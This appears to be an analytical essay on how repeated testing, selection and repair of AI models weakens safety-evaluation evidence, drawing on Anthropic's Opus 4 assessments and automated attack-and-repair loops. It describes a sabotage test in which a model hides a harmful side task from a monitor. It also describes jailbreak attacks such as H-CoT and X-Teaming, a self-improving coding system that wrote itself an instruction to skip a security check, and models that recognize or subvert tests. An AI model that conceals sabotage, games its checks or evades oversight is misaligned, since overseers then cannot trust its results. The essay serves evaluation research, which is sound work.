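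This was Anthropic's first broad alignment assessment, and the company called it a pilot. A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 listed high-stakes misalignment among the risks the company assesses under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules.

The table's last row leaves an important gap because Anthropic did not hire Apollo again for the final evaluations of Opus 4. A participant in the EA Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called this strange. Anthropic believes the final model would behave roughly like its other deployed models in scenarios like Apollo's, because it did so in similar scenarios in Anthropic's own automated audit.

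A second round by Apollo would have been especially informative because Apollo never gave Anthropic the full details of its evaluations. Anthropic knew the general findings and could train against the behaviour, but it could not train on the exact tests, so the tests would have influenced the released model only through those findings.

### How test results influenced training

Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, completed in October 2025, describes how early alignment tests affected training (Anthropic, 2025). The tests mainly influenced broad choices, such as how much safety training to use and how much of it should concern system prompts. As an experiment, Anthropic also created a few dozen training prompts with the same tool it used for its automated audit. It saw no appreciable change in the model's behaviour, even in the narrow areas the prompts targeted.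 The tool writes new scenarios each time, and Anthropic added dozens of new evaluations after making the prompts.

These details make it unlikely that the released model did well on the audit because it had learned the audit's scenarios. But the broad choices still gave the tests some influence over training, so later good results on similar tests are somewhat weaker evidence.

Anthropic did not meaningfully track or use one group of tests during training, those that measure the ability to commit sabotage. In one of these, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a second model flagging it as suspicious. When the second model could read its reasoning, Opus 4 never succeeded, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 11% of attempts. With its reasoning turned off, Opus 4 succeeded in 17%. SHADE-Arena measures whether a model can hide sabotage,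 so these results don't show whether Opus 4 would attempt any.

Anthropic also acknowledges that training probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. The absence of suspicious reasoning in other tests is therefore weaker evidence of good intentions.

For dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build biological weapons, Anthropic gave its decision-makers the scores of every snapshot, because different snapshots did better in different areas. The highest score in each area will tend to overestimate the released model's capabilities, as the best of several leaderboard scores does, but this errs on the side of caution because a higher score means more danger.

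The system card's account of this process refers to "multiple" snapshots without giving a number. This omission doesn't show that Anthropic tested few versions or failed to keep count. Anthropic does state, however, that it does not have the missing Apollo results.

Safety results from one snapshot also don't reliably predict results for the next. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 12 snapshots of OLMo 3, an open language model, gave unsafe answers to harmful requests at different stages of training. In the branch trained to follow instructions, the rate on one benchmark fell from 35.4% for the base model to 4.8% after the first stage of fine-tuning, then rose to 9.8% in the final version. A developer that tested only after the first stage would have underestimated the final rate by about half.

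### What outside evaluators could see

Apollo, an independent evaluator, tested an early version of Opus 4 directly but did not produce results for the released version. METR, also independent, reviewed the October report and could read the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also gave METR the prompts and transcripts from its automated audit, more details about the training pressure on the model's reasoning, and Apollo's private report to Anthropic.

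METR could therefore read about a version that Anthropic never released, and judge whether the company had good reasons for its redactions. To work out how much selection and repair affected the final results, an evaluator would need a record of every version tested, its scores, and what the developer changed after each failure. The record would show whether a model passed on the first attempt or the tenth, which matters when training ideas tend to fail together. It would also show which tests the developer consulted during development. No amount of testing on the released model can recover this history.

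### An automated cycle of testing and repair

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have automated much of this process. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, describe a loop that attacks a model, trains it to resist the attacks that worked, and keeps the new version only if it passes a set of tests. Zheng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Safin-1.5*, used the loop to improve the safety of a 35-billion-parameter language model. Each round has three stages:

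1. Automated methods attack the current model with harmful requests, and the loop collects the attacks that succeed.
2. The loop pairs each source of attacks with each of several training methods and tries every pair in a short, cheap run. It keeps the pairs, or recipes, that most reduce the success rate of attacks on a validation set. By default it keeps at most two.
3. It trains the model fully with each remaining recipe and tests the result. If a candidate fails, the loop revises the recipe and trains again.

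The test in the third stage, called a gate, has three conditions. Attacks must succeed less often against the candidate than against the current model. The candidate must also comply with harmless requests and follow detailed instructions nearly as well as the original model from before the first round. *ReSI* allows each of these two rates to fall by up to three percentage points. Comparing candidates with the original model prevents small losses from adding up over several rounds.

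The loop revises a recipe according to which condition the candidate failed. If the candidate refuses too many harmless requests, the loop adds harmless requests that resemble the attacks. If the candidate follows instructions less well, the loop adds general training examples or trains more gently. The loop promotes the passing candidate with the largest safety gain and starts the next round from it. If no candidate passes, the loop keeps the current model and stops.

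By default, each recipe gets up to four attempts in each of two training phases, so two recipes allow 16 full attempts per round. The loop can also test several checkpoints from one attempt.

Zheng and colleagues describe one failure and its repair. A candidate based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, failed the gate because it followed 92% of a set of instruction prompts, while the original had followed 98%. Training the failed candidate further with reinforcement learning raised the figure to 96% and cut the success rate of H-CoT attacks, which insert misleading text into a model's reasoning about safety, from 26% to 4%. The researchers selected this checkpoint over a later one with an attack success rate of 8%. On 50 requests, those rates amount to two successful attacks and four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published H-CoT result for the finished model is also 4%.

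### Whether the gate used the final test data

Zheng and colleagues state that the gate's examples from H-CoT and two usefulness tests, XSTest and IFEval, overlap with the final evaluation, so results on these three tests are not independent evidence. If a model already resists ordinary attacks well, as the Safin team's starting model, Safin-1, did, the gate measures its safety gain on 50 H-CoT requests. The final H-CoT test also has 50 requests.

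The Safin team drew its development tests from the same benchmarks. It also changed the model before running the loop, by moving hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security into parts of the network that it could delete before release. The loop trained the full model but tested it with these parts removed, because users would receive that version. In the table, lower is better for attacks and higher is better for usefulness:

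| Test | Used in development | Safin-1 | After the change, before the loop | Safin-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks | Yes | 2.10% | 2.10% | 1.20% |
| H-CoT attacks | Yes | 82.00% | 64.00% | 14.00% |
| HarmBench attacks | No | 0.25% | 1.00% | 1.25% |
| X-Teaming attacks | No | 64.78% | – | 32.08% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Yes | 88.40% | 95.20% | 86.80% |
| Instructions followed (IFEval) | Yes | 85.58% | 92.61% | 87.06% |
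| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | No | 77.10% | 79.20% | 76.80% |

The largest improvement was on H-CoT, which the loop also used to choose candidates. X-Teaming, in which AI agents adapt their attack over several turns of conversation, is better evidence because the loop didn't use it. The agents succeeded on 103 of 159 harmful goals against Safin-1 and on 51 against Safin-1.5, a difference far too large to be chance.

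Some of that improvement may come from removing hazardous knowledge. *ReSI* applied the loop to Safin-1 without removing that knowledge, and the X-Teaming rate fell from 64.78% to 43.40%. So the loop alone can improve resistance to a kind of attack that was not used in its training. On HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, Safin-1 had almost no room for improvement.

The scoring leaves room for doubt about all the attack results in *ReSI*. GPT-4o scores responses from 1 to 5 in both the gate and the final safety tests, and only a 5 counts as a successful attack. A response scored 4 contains explicitly prohibited content but doesn't completely fulfil the request. A candidate could therefore lower its attack success rate by producing responses that score 4 instead of 5, and any consistent error in GPT-4o's scoring would affect X-Teaming as well as the gate.

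Safin-1.5's rate of compliance with harmless requests was 8.4 points lower than that of the model that entered the loop, and its rate of following instruction prompts was 5.6 points lower. Both declines exceed the three points that *ReSI* allows. The Safin team may have set a looser limit for its gate, or compared candidates with Safin-1, against which compliance fell by only 1.6 points.

Chance could also have played a part, because the gate's samples are small. *ReSI* checks compliance on 50 harmless requests. If the original model complies with 48 of them, a candidate needs 47 to pass. A candidate with a true compliance rate of 86.8% would pass about 9% of the time on a random sample, and the loop may test many candidates.

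The safety condition is even easier to satisfy by luck, since any reduction in successful attacks is enough. If attacks succeeded 14% of the time against both the current model and a candidate, and their results on 50 requests were independent, the candidate would appear safer about 44% of the time. In practice, the gate as a whole was harder to pass than this suggests. For all four models in *ReSI*, the search ended because no candidate in the next round passed.

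Searching over recipes seems to have improved usefulness more than safety. The Safin team also applied A3, an alignment method with a fixed recipe, to the same model that entered the loop. H-CoT and HarmBench attacks succeeded at the same rates on the A3 version as on *Safin-1.5*. The A3 version followed only 72.5% of the instruction prompts, compared with 87.1% for *Safin-1.5*, but scored three points higher on knowledge questions.

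### Repairing a model without losing the evidence

The Opus 4 case is a good argument for testing repeatedly. Testing exposed the problem that led Anthropic to the missing dataset, and the company could then correct a specific mistake. Unlike retraining with a new seed, such a repair makes the next version more likely to be good before anyone tests it, so a pass after the repair can be more credible than one before it. A rule against retesting would also give developers a reason not to look for problems early.

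A repair can fix the test result without fixing the wider problem. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that repeatedly update themselves and notes that the scores used to accept an update can rise while correctness on outside measures falls.

They also describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a flawed benchmark led a self-improving coding system to write itself an instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A developer that runs an automated loop therefore has to check the accepted versions with tests that the loop doesn't use, because later rounds may not remove a flaw once a version containing it has been accepted.

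A pass is also less informative if the model recognizes the test. A classifier found possible signs of this in only 5 of the 414 audit transcripts for the final Opus 4. But by October 2025, Anthropic had seen warning signs in the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and expected that near-future models might be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment tests.

Developers can preserve some evidence by asking an outside evaluator to run a test only on the version they intend to release. As with a reserved test set, they need a new test if that version fails. Tools that write new scenarios each time, like Anthropic's automated audit, make new tests easier to produce, but only for the behaviours those scenarios cover.
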